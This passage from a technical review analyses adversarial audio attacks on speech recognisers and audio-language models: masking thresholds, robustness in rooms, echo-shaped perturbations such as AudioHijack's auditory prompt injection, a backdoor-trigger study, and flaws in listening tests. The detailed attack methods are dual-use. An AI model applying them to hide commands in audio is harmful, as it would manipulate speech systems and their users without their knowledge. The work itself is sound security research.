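| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.43% | 5.88 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

WER can exceed 100 per cent because it counts extra words as well as wrong and missing ones. If the target is "please open the door" and the recogniser returns six unrelated words, four are wrong and two are extra, so the WER is 6 / 4 = 150 per cent. A WER of 138 per cent suggests that Kaldi was still transcribing much of the original speech.

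The first few decibels of reduction in φ weaken the attack only slightly. Using the threshold with an allowance of 50 dB lowers φ by 3.4 dB, about half of the total fall in the table, and adds less than 5 points to the WER. Tightening λ from 20 to 10 dB lowers φ by only 0.8 dB and adds 56 points. It is odd that a 50 dB allowance helps at all, since it permits 100,000 times the maximum inaudible power under the psychoacoustic model. It probably helps because gradient scaling favours well-masked bins at any value of λ. Steering the search towards those bins weakens the attack much less than stopping it from using the others.

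Raising the allowance λ works better than running the attack for longer. With λ = 30 dB and 1,000 iterations, the WER was 7.50 per cent and φ was 6.85 dB. With λ = 50 dB and 500 iterations, both were slightly lower, at 6.96 per cent and 6.67 dB. Similarly, the successful examples had a higher average SNR with λ = 20 dB (21.8 dB) than with λ = 0 (19.4 dB), where the search needed more iterations and each one could add noise. With no threshold, the average was 15.9 dB.

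A strict threshold doesn't make the attack impossible, though. In another experiment, Schönherr and colleagues paired recordings and target sentences at random, 100 times for speech and 100 times for music, and ran the search until Kaldi returned the exact sentence or it reached 5,000 iterations. Failures ranged from 2 in 100 for speech with λ = 40 dB to 9 in 100 for music with λ = 0. Even the setting that gave a WER of 138 per cent after 500 iterations succeeded more than nine times in ten when allowed up to 5,000. The successful attacks did not necessarily stay below the threshold.

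### Music and long sentences

Music hides a perturbation better than speech does. With 500 iterations, φ for music was 4.9 dB without a threshold, 3.4 dB with λ = 20 dB and 2.0 dB with λ = 0. The first figure is the most informative because that version of the attack did not account for hearing, yet it left only half as much excess as in speech.

Schönherr and colleagues attribute the difference to the words already in a speech recording, which the attack has to suppress before it can insert its own. Music also tends to fill more of the spectrum and have fewer pauses, so it probably masks more of the perturbation. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

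At the strictest setting, WER was 77 per cent for music and 138 per cent for speech, but this gap exaggerates music's advantage. If a recogniser detects no words in a piece of music, it returns nothing and its WER is exactly 100 per cent, whereas if it keeps transcribing the original speech, its WER can exceed 100. The comparison at λ = 10 dB is fairer because both values are below 100, and music still did better, at 60 per cent against 93.

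Target length matters because each sound in the attacker's sentence needs its own few frames, and a denser target leaves less freedom to place each sound where the recording already resembles it. Schönherr and colleagues tested different numbers of speech sounds per second of recording, with λ = 20 dB and 200 examples per rate. The WER was lowest at four sounds per second and clearly higher at faster rates. Ordinary speech has ten or more per second, so a sentence that fills the whole recording at normal speaking speed is far too dense by this measure. At four per second, a ten-second clip has room for 40 sounds, or about a dozen short words.

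Ettenhofer and colleagues tried four target sentences on the same 50 speech recordings. The table gives the share of recordings for which the search found a working perturbation. The last two columns are for perturbations that also had to work in simulated rooms.

| Target sentence | Characters | L2 penalty | Masking penalty | L2 penalty, rooms | Masking penalty, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
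| Please open the door | 20 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| It is manifest that man is now subject | 38 | 98% | 98% | 54% | 74% |
| But the bear maintained the seat it had taken | 45 | 96% | 98% | 86% | 82% |
| Their assumed character changed with their changing opportunities | 65 | 84% | 86% | 48% | 50% |

Factors other than length also affect how easy a sentence is to insert. When the attack had to survive simulated rooms, the sentence about the bear was easier to insert than the shorter one about man.

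The masking penalty did not reduce the success rate, but it allowed a much louder perturbation. Without simulated rooms, the average SNR was 22.7 dB with the L2 penalty and 7.1 dB with the masking penalty, a difference of about 37 times in perturbation power. Whether inaudibility weakens an attack therefore depends on what the attack is compared with. A masking constraint weakens an attack that previously had no constraint, but it can be as easy to satisfy as a limit on total energy.

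### Why Lingvo gave in every time

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* reports attacks on 1,000 recordings, each with a different full sentence as its target. Lingvo transcribed every target sentence without an error, although it had transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the original recordings without one.

The apparent conflict with the Kaldi results comes from how the two attacks handle failure. The Kaldi attack uses a fixed λ, so it fails if the threshold leaves too few bins open. The Lingvo attack relaxes its masking penalty whenever the transcript is wrong, so it is almost guaranteed to succeed, and its success rate doesn't show how much inaudibility weakens the attack.

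The Lingvo attack also ran for 5,000 iterations, against 500 for the Kaldi attack. When the Kaldi attack was allowed up to 5,000, its success rate was 91 to 98 per cent, much closer to the Lingvo attack's. The Lingvo targets were about as long as the sentences they replaced, because the researchers considered it unrealistic to turn a ten-word clip into a twenty-word transcript. The Kaldi experiment used the same target sentence for every clip, whatever its length. The recognisers differ too, so these results don't show which method hides a perturbation better.

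The masking attack by Wang, Guo and Xie also rarely failed in its second stage, perhaps partly because speaker identification is an easier target than a full sentence.

### Newer systems

Makarov and colleagues repeated the experiment with λ in their 2025 attack on models that remove background noise from speech. They transcribed the models' output with five versions of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recogniser, and measured success by comparing the transcripts with the target sentence.

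The attack capped the perturbation's total energy and ran for 150 iterations on each of 100 pairs of recordings. For the model that predicts clean speech directly, the WER was about 20 per cent at both λ = 40 dB and λ = 20 dB, but 137 per cent at λ = 0. The pattern resembles the one for Kaldi seven years earlier, with the attack weakening modestly at first and then failing as the allowance disappears.

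Tightening λ did not make the altered input much cleaner, at least as measured by SNR and POLQA, a successor to PESQ. SNR stayed between about 8 and 13 dB, and the POLQA score between 2.55 and 3.19. The energy cap had a much larger effect, as these results for λ = 20 dB show.

| Energy cap (ε) | WER against the target | SNR of the input | POLQA of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 7.7 dB | 2.40 |
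| 15 | 17% | 5.6 dB | 2.26 |
| 10 | 20% | 12.9 dB | 3.19 |
| 3 | 117% | 32.5 dB | 4.59 |

Judging by POLQA scores, the perturbation was close to transparent only when the attack had stopped working. An attacker who wants a quiet perturbation therefore needs the energy cap as well as λ. The recordings in this study already contained background noise, some of it louder than the speech, which makes a perturbation harder to hear than it would be in a clean recording.

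Some recent attacks on speech recognisers don't use a masking threshold. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, attacked live speech at a fixed SNR of 20 dB, so the perturbation had 1 per cent of the power of the speech it covered. Their program records the start of an utterance, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates three seconds of perturbation to play over the speech that follows. The attack is untargeted, and WER is measured against the words actually spoken, so a high WER means the attack succeeded.

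On wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 recogniser that takes the raw waveform, the WER rose from 2 to 35.6 per cent in the best case. White noise at the same SNR changed it by at most 0.2 points, so the damage came from the perturbation's shape, not its loudness. The best case assumes that the program needs no time to compute, but it takes about 0.6 seconds on average. With delays of 0.5 or 1 second, the WER was between 11 and 21 per cent.

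Xie and colleagues chose SNR because limits on how much each audio sample can change correlate poorly with what people hear. SNR shares much of this weakness, and the study included no listening tests. Its results show how much damage a fairly quiet perturbation can do, but not how much weaker the attack becomes when the perturbation must be inaudible.

### Through a simulated room

The Lingvo examples that worked every time as files never worked when played through the air in simulated rooms, and neither did examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

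A room adds echoes, which are delayed and weakened copies of the sound. The pattern of echoes between a loudspeaker and a microphone is the room impulse response, r, and applying it to a recording is a convolution, written ∗. The attacker doesn't know r in advance. The usual remedy, expectation over transformation, comes from research on images and minimises the average loss over many possible rooms:

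E [ ℓ(f((x + δ) ∗ r), t) ]

Here E is the average over randomly chosen values of r. The program can't compute this average exactly, so it uses one randomly chosen room at each iteration. Over many iterations, changes that help in one room but hurt in another tend to cancel out, while those that help in most rooms accumulate.

The version in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* used 1,000 simulated rooms to build the examples and 100 new ones to test them. It first lowered the limit on the largest sample for as long as the attack worked in a single random room. It then raised the limit by 300 or 400 units, roughly 1 per cent of full scale, required the attack to work in several random rooms at once, and added the masking loss last. The table shows how often Lingvo transcribed the sentence exactly in the new rooms.

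| Sound played in the simulated rooms | Exact transcripts | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, judged against its true text | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| Attack without masking, limit raised by 300 | 63.0% | 14.5% |
| Attack without masking, limit raised by 400 | 64.6% | 13.8% |
| Attack with masking, starting from the 300 version | 49.7% | 23.0% |

Masking lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, and the full drop may be larger. For 19 per cent of the robust examples, the search never found a version with masking that still worked in eight random training rooms. If the 49.7 per cent success rate covers only the other 81 per cent of examples, counting the missing 19 per cent as failures lowers it to about 40 per cent.

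Masking seemed to help in the results of Ettenhofer and colleagues. With simulated rooms, their search succeeded on 76.5 per cent of recordings with the masking penalty and 71.5 per cent with the L2 penalty. The WER in the test rooms was also lower with masking, at 26 per cent compared with 37 per cent. The two studies made different comparisons. The Lingvo experiment added masking as an extra constraint on an attack that already worked, whereas Ettenhofer and colleagues replaced a penalty on all energy with one on only the energy above the masking threshold. This let the search add more energy, and the SNR fell to 3.6 dB, so the perturbation had 44 per cent of the power of the speech.

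### Why rooms demand a louder perturbation

An attack that only has to work for one file can rely on very small changes to exact samples. Echoes smear these changes over time, so an attack for unknown rooms needs changes that survive smearing, and these have less effect for the same energy. Preparing Ettenhofer and colleagues' L2 attack for rooms lowered its SNR from 22.7 to 15.6 dB, which means the added noise had about five times as much power relative to the original audio.

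Background noise limits how quiet a perturbation can be. If speech reaches the microphone at 65 dB and the room's noise at 35 dB, a perturbation 31 dB weaker than the speech arrives at 34 dB, just below the noise. Loudspeakers and microphones also boost some frequencies and weaken others. A small loudspeaker, for example, reproduces little bass, so it loses most of the perturbation's low-frequency content.

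Timing causes a subtler problem. A recogniser that receives a file cuts it into frames starting from the first sample, so the attacker knows which samples share a frame. But a microphone may start recording at any moment. If a new frame begins every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples, there are 160 possible alignments, and an attack on the file is optimised for only one. Ettenhofer and colleagues credit Dörr and colleagues (2020) with identifying this as a form of overfitting in systems that use MFCCs, and with solving it by randomly shifting the audio during the search. Their own attack combines the shift with random noise and eight simulated rooms at each iteration.

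A room can also expose a perturbation that the original sound would have masked. The room filters both sounds in the same way at any one frequency, but a masker often hides sounds at other frequencies, where the room's effect may differ. In the earlier example, a 70 dB tone at 1 kHz masked a 40 dB tone at 1.1 kHz, which was nearly 12 dB below the masking threshold. If a reflection 90 per cent as large as the direct sound travels about 1.5 metres further and arrives 4.5 milliseconds later, it nearly cancels the direct sound at 1 kHz and lowers the masker to 50 dB. At 1.1 kHz it reinforces the direct sound and raises the perturbation to about 45 dB. The masking threshold at 1.1 kHz falls to 27 dB, 18 dB below the perturbation. A listener elsewhere in the room might still hear nothing unusual.

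### In a real office

Ettenhofer and colleagues also played their examples in a small office, with a loudspeaker and a microphone 50 centimetres apart on a desk. The attack without masking had produced the exact sentence "please open the door" in 86 per cent of simulated tests, but it never did so in the office. Across all four target sentences, the WER was about 95 per cent without masking and 97 per cent with it. (One of the paper's tables assigns these values to the wrong attacks, but the text and two other tables agree on them.) The recogniser often transcribed single words from the target. Without masking, the WER rose to 97.6 per cent with the loudspeaker 2 metres away and 99.0 per cent at 3 metres.

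These attacks nearly always failed in the office, so the results there can't show how much masking weakens an attack. They do show that success in simulated rooms is weak evidence of success in real ones. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that their simulation left out something important, possibly how the loudspeaker and microphone alter the sound.

Yakura and Sakuma's 2018 attack worked over the air, but with a much louder perturbation. Their method added a band-pass filter and random noise to the simulated echoes. According to *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, it was highly effective for phrases of two or three words but not for full sentences.

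### Sounding natural instead of silent

An attacker who can't keep a perturbation quiet enough may try to make it sound ordinary. *Metamorph*, a 2020 attack that Ettenhofer and colleagues describe, made its perturbations resemble natural background sounds such as birdsong. Its creators reported success at up to 6 metres.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, disguise the perturbation as room echo. Their attack, AudioHijack, targets models that take in sound and respond in text or speech. It cuts the recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and convolves each with a short, adjustable filter instead of adding a separate signal. Each filter starts as a real room impulse response, and the attack penalizes differences between the result and the same recording with natural echo. It also blends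 the edges of the pieces and restores the original average level.

This design has some of the benefits of a masking threshold without computing one. Convolution multiplies the spectrum of the recording, X, by that of the filter, K. If K₀ is the natural echo, the difference between the altered sound and the naturally echoing one is X · (K − K₀), which is small at frequencies where the recording has little energy. A filter also can't turn a steady tone into hiss, so the perturbation of a tonal sound stays mostly tonal. This avoids much of the trouble psychoacoustic models have with noise masked by tones. The echo can still continue into a pause after a word, as it would in a real room.

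Chen and colleagues compared this method with two that add a perturbation in the usual way. Mel-cepstral distortion (MCD) is lower when two sounds have more similar MFCCs.

| Perturbation | SNR, speech | SNR, everyday sounds | SNR, music | MCD, speech | PESQ, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, with a max-norm limit | 9.9 dB | 12.8 dB | 14.7 dB | 8.36 | 1.18 |
| Added, with an L2 penalty | 22.2 dB | 25.3 dB | 27.2 dB | 5.56 | 2.23 |
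| Shaped as an echo | 29.3 dB | 28.6 dB | 30.1 dB | 4.16 | 3.16 |

Chen and colleagues measured the echo method's distortion against a version of the recording that already had natural echo, so their figures isolate the adversarial part but leave out the echo itself, which is the most obvious change. Someone who compared the result with the original, dry recording could hear that it now seemed to come from a room. The method is therefore better suited to making an attack inconspicuous than imperceptible, even though the paper's title uses the word "imperceptible".

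Chen and colleagues also left masking-based attacks out of the comparison because earlier work had found that simple filtering can remove such perturbations. That is a reason to doubt their durability, but it doesn't affect how they sound. Without a masking-based attack, the table can't show whether an artificial echo is less noticeable than a well-masked perturbation.

Confining the change to a short part of a recording also makes it less noticeable. In one experiment, AudioHijack altered only 15 seconds of clips lasting up to ten minutes. Averaging the distortion over the whole clip would make such an attack look much quieter than it is. If the recording has a steady level and the SNR is 20 dB in the altered part, the SNR over all ten minutes is 36 dB, but a listener hears the same noise during those 15 seconds. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the SNR only over the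 stretch of speech they attack.

### What the cost depends on

The carrier sound matters most when the attacker is free to choose it. An attacker who can pick dense music has an easier task than one who must alter a particular sentence in a quiet recording.

The choice of target can matter just as much. Schwarzer and colleagues mainly wanted to make the output of noise-removal models unintelligible, and could keep their perturbations well below the usual masking threshold. Makarov and colleagues wanted the same kind of system to output a specific sentence, and failed with λ = 0.

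Attack strength also depends on the model. With λ = 20 dB and the same energy cap, Makarov and colleagues reported a WER of 20 per cent on the model that predicts clean speech directly and 80 per cent on a diffusion model. The attack on the diffusion model was also more audible, with an SNR of 7.9 dB compared with 12.9 dB. Without constraints, the WER on the diffusion model was still 47 per cent, even though the perturbation had more than 12 times the power of the original recording. When the researchers fixed the random noise that the model uses to build its output, the WER fell to 27 per cent, so part of the protection came from randomness that an attacker normally can't predict.

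Perturbations built for one model may also have little effect on another. Xie and colleagues built perturbations for wav2vec 2.0 that raised the WER of a related recogniser, HuBERT, to as much as 19 per cent, but changed the WER of a small version of Whisper by only about 1.5 points from its usual 4 per cent. Whisper may still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

A live attack is stronger when the attacker knows more of the speech. Xie and colleagues tested this on wav2vec 2.0 with no delay. A single perturbation for every utterance gave an average WER of 13.8 per cent. Using the start of the utterance raised this to 15.6, and adding its transcript and a guess at the next words raised it to 27.9. An offline attack with the whole recording reached no more than 17 per cent. This can't be the true limit, because an attacker with the whole recording could always use the same perturbation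 as one with only part of it. The offline search probably failed to find the stronger perturbations available to it.

An attacker who plays the audio through the air also benefits from knowing the room. Ettenhofer and colleagues found that an attack prepared with 32 echo patterns produced the exact sentence in 14 to 18 per cent of simulated tests. The rate rose to 46 to 48 per cent with 128 patterns, and to 86 per cent with new patterns at every iteration. Drawing the patterns from many rooms instead of many positions in one room made little difference, so the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone may matter more than the room's size or walls.

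In the real office, they tried several ranges of reverberation time, the time an echo takes to die away. Preparing the attack only for times between 0.4 and 0.5 seconds lowered the WER for "please open the door" from 95 to 75 per cent, and 8.4 per cent of playbacks gave the exact sentence. Two of the 50 files worked every time. However, Ettenhofer and colleagues note that an earlier attack on Kaldi had the opposite result, with a higher WER when the simulated reverberation time was closer to the real room's.

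## Can listeners hear the perturbations?

Listeners almost never make out the attacker's hidden sentence, but they often hear that something is wrong with the sound. A perturbation that nobody notices in a file played alone may be obvious when listeners can compare the file with the original, so the result of a listening test depends heavily on what the researchers ask. Some papers cite tests that don't measure audibility as evidence that perturbations are inaudible.

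### What each test measures

| Test | What the listener does | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single file | Hears one clip and reports any noise or oddity | The attack is inconspicuous |
| Choice from a pair | Hears both versions and picks the original | The attack is imperceptible |
| Same or different | Hears two clips and looks for any difference | The attack is imperceptible |
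| ABX | Hears A and B, then decides which of them X repeats | The attack is imperceptible |
| Transcription | Writes down the words | The speech is still intelligible and the hidden command is not |
| MUSHRA | Rates several versions from 0 to 100 | One version sounds better than another |

Listeners who guess are right about 50 per cent of the time in a pair choice or an ABX test. Single-file and same-or-different tests have no such baseline, because people report noise in clean files and differences between identical ones, so researchers have to include unaltered material and count the false alarms. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022), which attacks models that predict speech quality, includes a well-designed test of this kind. Its 35 participants judged 30 pairs, nine of which contained the same file twice, and could replay each pair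 as often as they liked.

In a MUSHRA test ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), the listener compares several unlabelled versions of a sound with the original. One version is a copy of the original (the hidden reference), and another is deliberately poor (the anchor). Vadillo and Santana point out that engineers mainly use MUSHRA for sounds of intermediate quality, and that other tests exist for very small impairments.

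### Hearing the words

Schönherr and colleagues tested their Kaldi attack by asking 22 listeners to transcribe audio over headphones in a soundproof chamber. Each listener heard nine original clips, nine adversarial examples and three recordings of the perturbation alone. The word error rate, measured against the words actually spoken, was 12.59 per cent for the originals and 12.61 per cent for the adversarial examples. Both rates are fairly high because the sentences were difficult and none of the listeners was a native speaker of English. Nobody recognised any speech in the perturbation alone.

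This is good evidence that listeners did not make out the hidden sentence and could still understand the original. We can infer little from it about whether they heard the noise, because a listener can hear the hum of a fan and still transcribe a talk just as accurately.

Several other early studies only asked people to identify what was said. In *Did you hear that?* (2018), Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava had 23 people label 1,500 altered one-word commands. The listeners chose the original word 89 per cent of the time and the attacker's word 0.6 per cent of the time. The study gives no figure for unaltered clips, so it isn't clear how many of the other errors the attack caused. *SirenAttack* (2019) tested both kinds of clip. Listeners recognised 93.5 per cent of the unaltered commands and 92 per cent of the altered ones, but 10.5 per cent of participants called the altered ones noisy.

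Yakura and Sakuma made their test harder by showing listeners eight phrases and asking which one a clip contained. The published percentages correspond to 150 answers across six clips, of which 104 were "not sure". Six of the other 46 were correct, or 13 per cent, about what guessing would give. However, some listeners who answered "not sure" may have had weak impressions that they didn't report. In *Can you hear me now?* (2020), listeners who had to choose which of two garbled clips contained speech were right 70.6 per cent of the time.

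People can also notice a voice at volumes far too low for them to understand it. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a simpler attack, which adds ordinary speech to a video's soundtrack to mislead a model that processes both video and audio. Sixteen people rated 30 videos, with these results at three of the seven volume settings.

| Volume of the added speech | Noticed a voice | Understood every word | Attack success on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
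|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

With the added speech muted, the model gave the attacker's answer 18.3 per cent of the time. At the middle setting, most people heard the voice but hardly anyone made out all of it, so an attack could pass a comprehension test even though most people notice it. The listening test had no silent condition, so some of the 22.7 per cent in the first row may be false alarms.

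### Rating against the original

Schönherr and colleagues also ran a MUSHRA test, in which their attack did much worse. Thirty people rated nine recordings, three each of speech, music and birdsong. Each recording had three masked versions, with threshold allowances of 0, 20 and 40 dB. Listeners almost always gave the hidden original 100 points, and for every recording they gave the lowest rating to the anchor, an attack that ignored the hearing thresholds.

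The masked versions scored significantly higher than the anchor, so masking made the attack less audible. But listeners usually rated the original higher than the masked versions. The exception was one of the birdsong recordings, where the masked versions often scored above 80, close to the original. An allowance of 0 dB had the highest average score, but only its advantage over 40 dB was statistically significant.

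These results come from attentive listeners. The researchers excluded the three people who, in more than 15 per cent of cases, rated the hidden original below 90 or the anchor above 90, leaving 27. A person who heard no difference between the original and the masked versions could pass both checks by rating them all 100, so the rule didn't determine the result. Eisenhofer and colleagues later used MUSHRA to judge attacks on their defence.

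### One file or two

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* tested the same attack on Lingvo in three ways. The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each person did 20 tasks of one kind. The clips came from 100 recordings chosen at random from the study's 1,000. The researchers also attacked each of these recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method, using the same target phrase.

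In the single-file test, people heard background noise in 19 per cent of the clean clips, 23 per cent of the masked attacks and 66 per cent of the Carlini and Wagner attacks. The difference between the clean clips and the masked attacks was not statistically significant. People did better when they could also hear the original, which they picked over the masked attack 66 per cent of the time and over the Carlini and Wagner attack 82 per cent of the time. In the same-or-different test, they reported a difference in 15 per cent of identical pairs, 24 per cent of pairs with a masked attack and 76 per cent of pairs with a Carlini and Wagner attack.

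The version built to keep working in simulated rooms was far easier to hear. Listeners reported noise in 83 per cent of the masked examples, all of the unmasked ones and 6 per cent of clean clips. They picked the original over the masked version 89 per cent of the time. Masking still helped, since listeners found the masked version less distorted than the unmasked one in 91 per cent of comparisons.

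Ettenhofer and colleagues used similar questions but got much worse results for a masked attack. In their browser survey, 25 colleagues and friends each judged two clips of every type. Listeners rated 82 per cent of the originals clean, but only 36 per cent of the masked attacks and 14 per cent of the attacks with an L2 penalty. They judged 90 per cent of identical pairs to be identical, compared with 44 per cent of pairs with a masked attack and none of those with an L2 penalty.

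The masked attack sounded cleaner than the L2 attack, even though its perturbation had about 37 times the power. Listeners also ranked its quality best of the four versions, with an average rank of 1.18, against 2.58 for the L2 attack. This is strong evidence that where the noise is placed matters more than its total energy, and equally clear evidence that listeners could hear this masked attack.

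### One scale for different tests

The percentages above are hard to compare because the tests have different baselines and some people report noise more readily than others. The sensitivity index d′, from signal detection theory, puts them on one scale. For a single-file test,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of altered files in which people report noise, and F is the same share for clean files. z(p) is the point on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the area lies, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1.

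The model assumes that every clip gives the listener an impression of noisiness that varies at random, and that the perturbation raises the average impression by d′ standard deviations. The listener reports noise when the impression exceeds a personal cutoff. A listener who reports noise readily has a low cutoff, which raises both H and F, and the subtraction cancels the effect.

In a pair choice, the listener compares two impressions, and the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one. If P is the share of correct choices,

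d′ = √2 · z(P)

For the masked Lingvo attack, the single-file result gives a d′ of −0.74 − (−0.88) = 0.14, and the pair choice gives a d′ of 1.41 · 0.41 = 0.58. A d′ of 0 means listeners are guessing. In a pair choice, a d′ of 1 corresponds to 76 per cent correct and 2.5 to 96 per cent. The table applies the same formulas to the other published percentages.

| Attack | Noise reported, clean / altered | d′, single file | Original picked | d′, pair |
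|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingvo, masked | 19% / 23% | 0.14 | 66% | 0.58 |
| Carlini and Wagner, same study | 19% / 66% | 1.3 | 82% | 1.3 |
| Lingvo, masked, for rooms | 6% / 83% | 2.5 | 89% | 1.7 |
| Lingvo, unmasked, for rooms | 6% / 100% | no finite value | 97% | 2.7 |
| Ettenhofer, masked | 18% / 64% | 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Ettenhofer, L2 penalty | 18% / 86% | 2.0 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Ettenhofer, masked, for rooms | 18% / 94% | 2.5 | 86% | 1.5 |

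The table leaves out the same-or-different results because their d′ depends on how listeners compare the sounds. For the masked Lingvo attack, the single-file formula gives a d′ of 0.33, but a model in which listeners judge the size of the difference between the two clips gives about 0.96.

Letting listeners hear the original as well raised the estimate for the masked Lingvo attack about fourfold but made no difference for the louder Carlini and Wagner attack. One likely reason is that background noise already varies between recordings, so a faint perturbation is hard to pick out in a single clip. A listener with both versions can ignore the noise they share.

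In both studies, the masked attacks built for rooms had a single-file d′ of about 2.5. At least with these methods, masking doesn't come close to hiding a perturbation that has to work despite echoes.

The gap between 0.14 and 1.3 for the two masked attacks on files is harder to explain. Ettenhofer and colleagues used a less strict masking threshold and forced the same few sentences into every recording, whatever its length. They also asked listeners about "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations", while the question in the Lingvo study covered only background noise. Eight of the ten clips in their single-file test were attacks, which may have made listeners more alert. The researchers didn't vary these factors separately, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered.

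Asking listeners to pick the original from a pair can also underestimate audibility, because they may hear a difference without knowing which version is the original. In Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey, nobody judged an L2 attack identical to the original, yet listeners picked the attack as the original in a fifth of the choices.

### What pooled percentages hide

All of these d′ values come from percentages pooled over many people and clips, and very different groups of listeners can produce the same percentage. The 66 per cent of correct choices for the masked Lingvo attack could mean that all listeners have the same slight ability to hear it. It could also mean that 32 per cent of them heard the perturbation every time and the rest guessed, since 0.32 + 0.68 · 0.5 = 0.66.

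The single-file result has the same ambiguity. If one listener in twenty always heard the perturbation and the others reported noise as often as they do in clean clips, the pooled figure would be the published 23 per cent. Clips can differ in the same way, with the perturbation obvious in a few and hard to hear in many others.

Pooling listeners' answers can also lower d′. Suppose a cautious listener reports noise in 50 per cent of altered clips and 2 per cent of clean ones, while a suspicious listener reports it in 98 per cent of altered clips and 50 per cent of clean ones. Each has a d′ of about 2, but their pooled rates of 74 and 26 per cent give a d′ of 1.3. Researchers can avoid this by computing d′ for each listener and publishing the spread, but that requires more answers per person than most of these studies collected.

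In Ettenhofer and colleagues' same-or-different test, listeners failed to tell a masked attack from the original in 44 per cent of their answers. The paper describes this figure as the share of participants who couldn't tell the difference. But 25 people judged two pairs each, so 44 per cent is 22 answers out of 50, which could have come from 11 people who were fooled twice or 22 who were fooled once.

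### From "no significant difference" to "imperceptible"

A result that isn't statistically significant is compatible with no difference, but it may be equally compatible with a large one. In the Lingvo study, 77 people remained after exclusions. If they were spread evenly over the three tests, and the tasks evenly over the types of clip, each single-file percentage is based on about 170 answers. The 95 per cent interval for the 4-point difference between masked and clean clips then runs from about −5 to 13 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would have required about 470 independent answers for each type of clip.

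Small listening tests can easily miss real differences. If listeners can pick the original 66 per cent of the time, a test with only 20 choices will fail to reach significance at the usual 5 per cent level nearly three times in four. Schönherr and colleagues found no difference in transcription errors, but they used a stricter 1 per cent level. A stricter level reduces the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, but it also makes a finding of no difference more likely.

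When listeners in the Lingvo study chose between paired files, they did 16 percentage points better than chance, which is evidence against calling the attack imperceptible. The single-file result supports the weaker claim that the attack is inconspicuous.

Recent studies do not consistently use larger samples. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes a masked attack on models that turn speech into discrete units. Twenty volunteers compared the attacked audio with the original and rated its quality, its content and the speaker's voice. The researchers justify this number by citing earlier studies with 24 and 36 participants, but those studies don't establish how small a difference a test with 20 people can detect. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* is an exception, with 200 volunteers.

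With enough answers, a listening test can also show that a claim is too generous. *GhostWord* (2026) describes a backdoor attack, in which altered training recordings teach a recogniser to make an error whenever a hidden trigger is present. Twenty people each heard 50 recordings with the trigger in one word, and had to pick that word from three candidates or answer "none". They were right in 42.4 per cent of the 1,000 trials, which the researchers call "only modestly above" the guessing rate. That rate is 25 per cent for guesses among all four answers and 33 per cent for guesses among the three words. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so listeners did clearly better than chance, even if answers from the same person are somewhat correlated. Every recording contained the trigger, so listeners who did not notice it and answered "none" also lowered the score.

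Online listeners may have cheap earphones, a noisy room or the volume set too low, all of which can hide a perturbation. Travers and colleagues argue that testing a claim of imperceptibility requires a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones, and report that volume and concentration changed what they could hear. They consider an online survey adequate for their own question of whether a clip could plausibly be genuine. About a third of the listeners in Ettenhofer and colleagues' survey used loudspeakers. That survey also showed a small picture of each clip's waveform, which could have helped people spot differences by eye.

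Even in a laboratory, one volume setting isn't enough, because turning the sound down can expose a masked component. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), which presents an attack on systems that detect AI-generated singing, at least varied the equipment. Twenty listeners with a background in music judged 150 clips over loudspeakers and 150 over good headphones. But the comparison test labelled each clip as original or adversarial, so listeners may have reported a difference because they expected one.

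Listening tests can reasonably leave out failed attacks, which are no threat, but two studies narrowed their selection further in ways that favour small perturbations. Schönherr and colleagues chose examples that had succeeded within 500 iterations, which favours recordings and sentences that need little change. For each combination of music and phrase, Yakura and Sakuma chose the quietest perturbation that had worked every time. The Lingvo study avoided this bias because its attack had succeeded on every recording and its listening clips were a random sample.

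The choice of clean clips matters just as much. In Travers and colleagues' survey, people rated clips from one attack with a large perturbation abnormal 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 30.0 per cent for randomly chosen genuine clips and 46.2 per cent for noisy genuine ones. The attack's d′ is 0.8 against the random clips and 0.4 against the noisy ones, so a researcher could halve the attack's apparent audibility by comparing it with noisier speech.

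People in the Lingvo study spotted the attacks better in the second half of their 20 tasks, but the improvement, though significant, was only about 3 per cent. Twenty short tasks are little training compared with the experience of a sound engineer or a fraud investigator, so the test can't show how much such a person would learn to hear in the attacks. Ettenhofer and colleagues put the questions that would teach people what an attack sounds like near the end of their survey, so the early answers are closer to those of a naive listener.

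People who know a clip may have been manipulated listen harder, and may also imagine noise that isn't there. In the Lingvo study, false alarms fell from 19 to 6 per cent when the test used the much noisier attacks built to be played in a room. The researchers think hearing obvious examples made the clean clips easier to recognise. The same clean recording can therefore get different ratings depending on what else is in the test.

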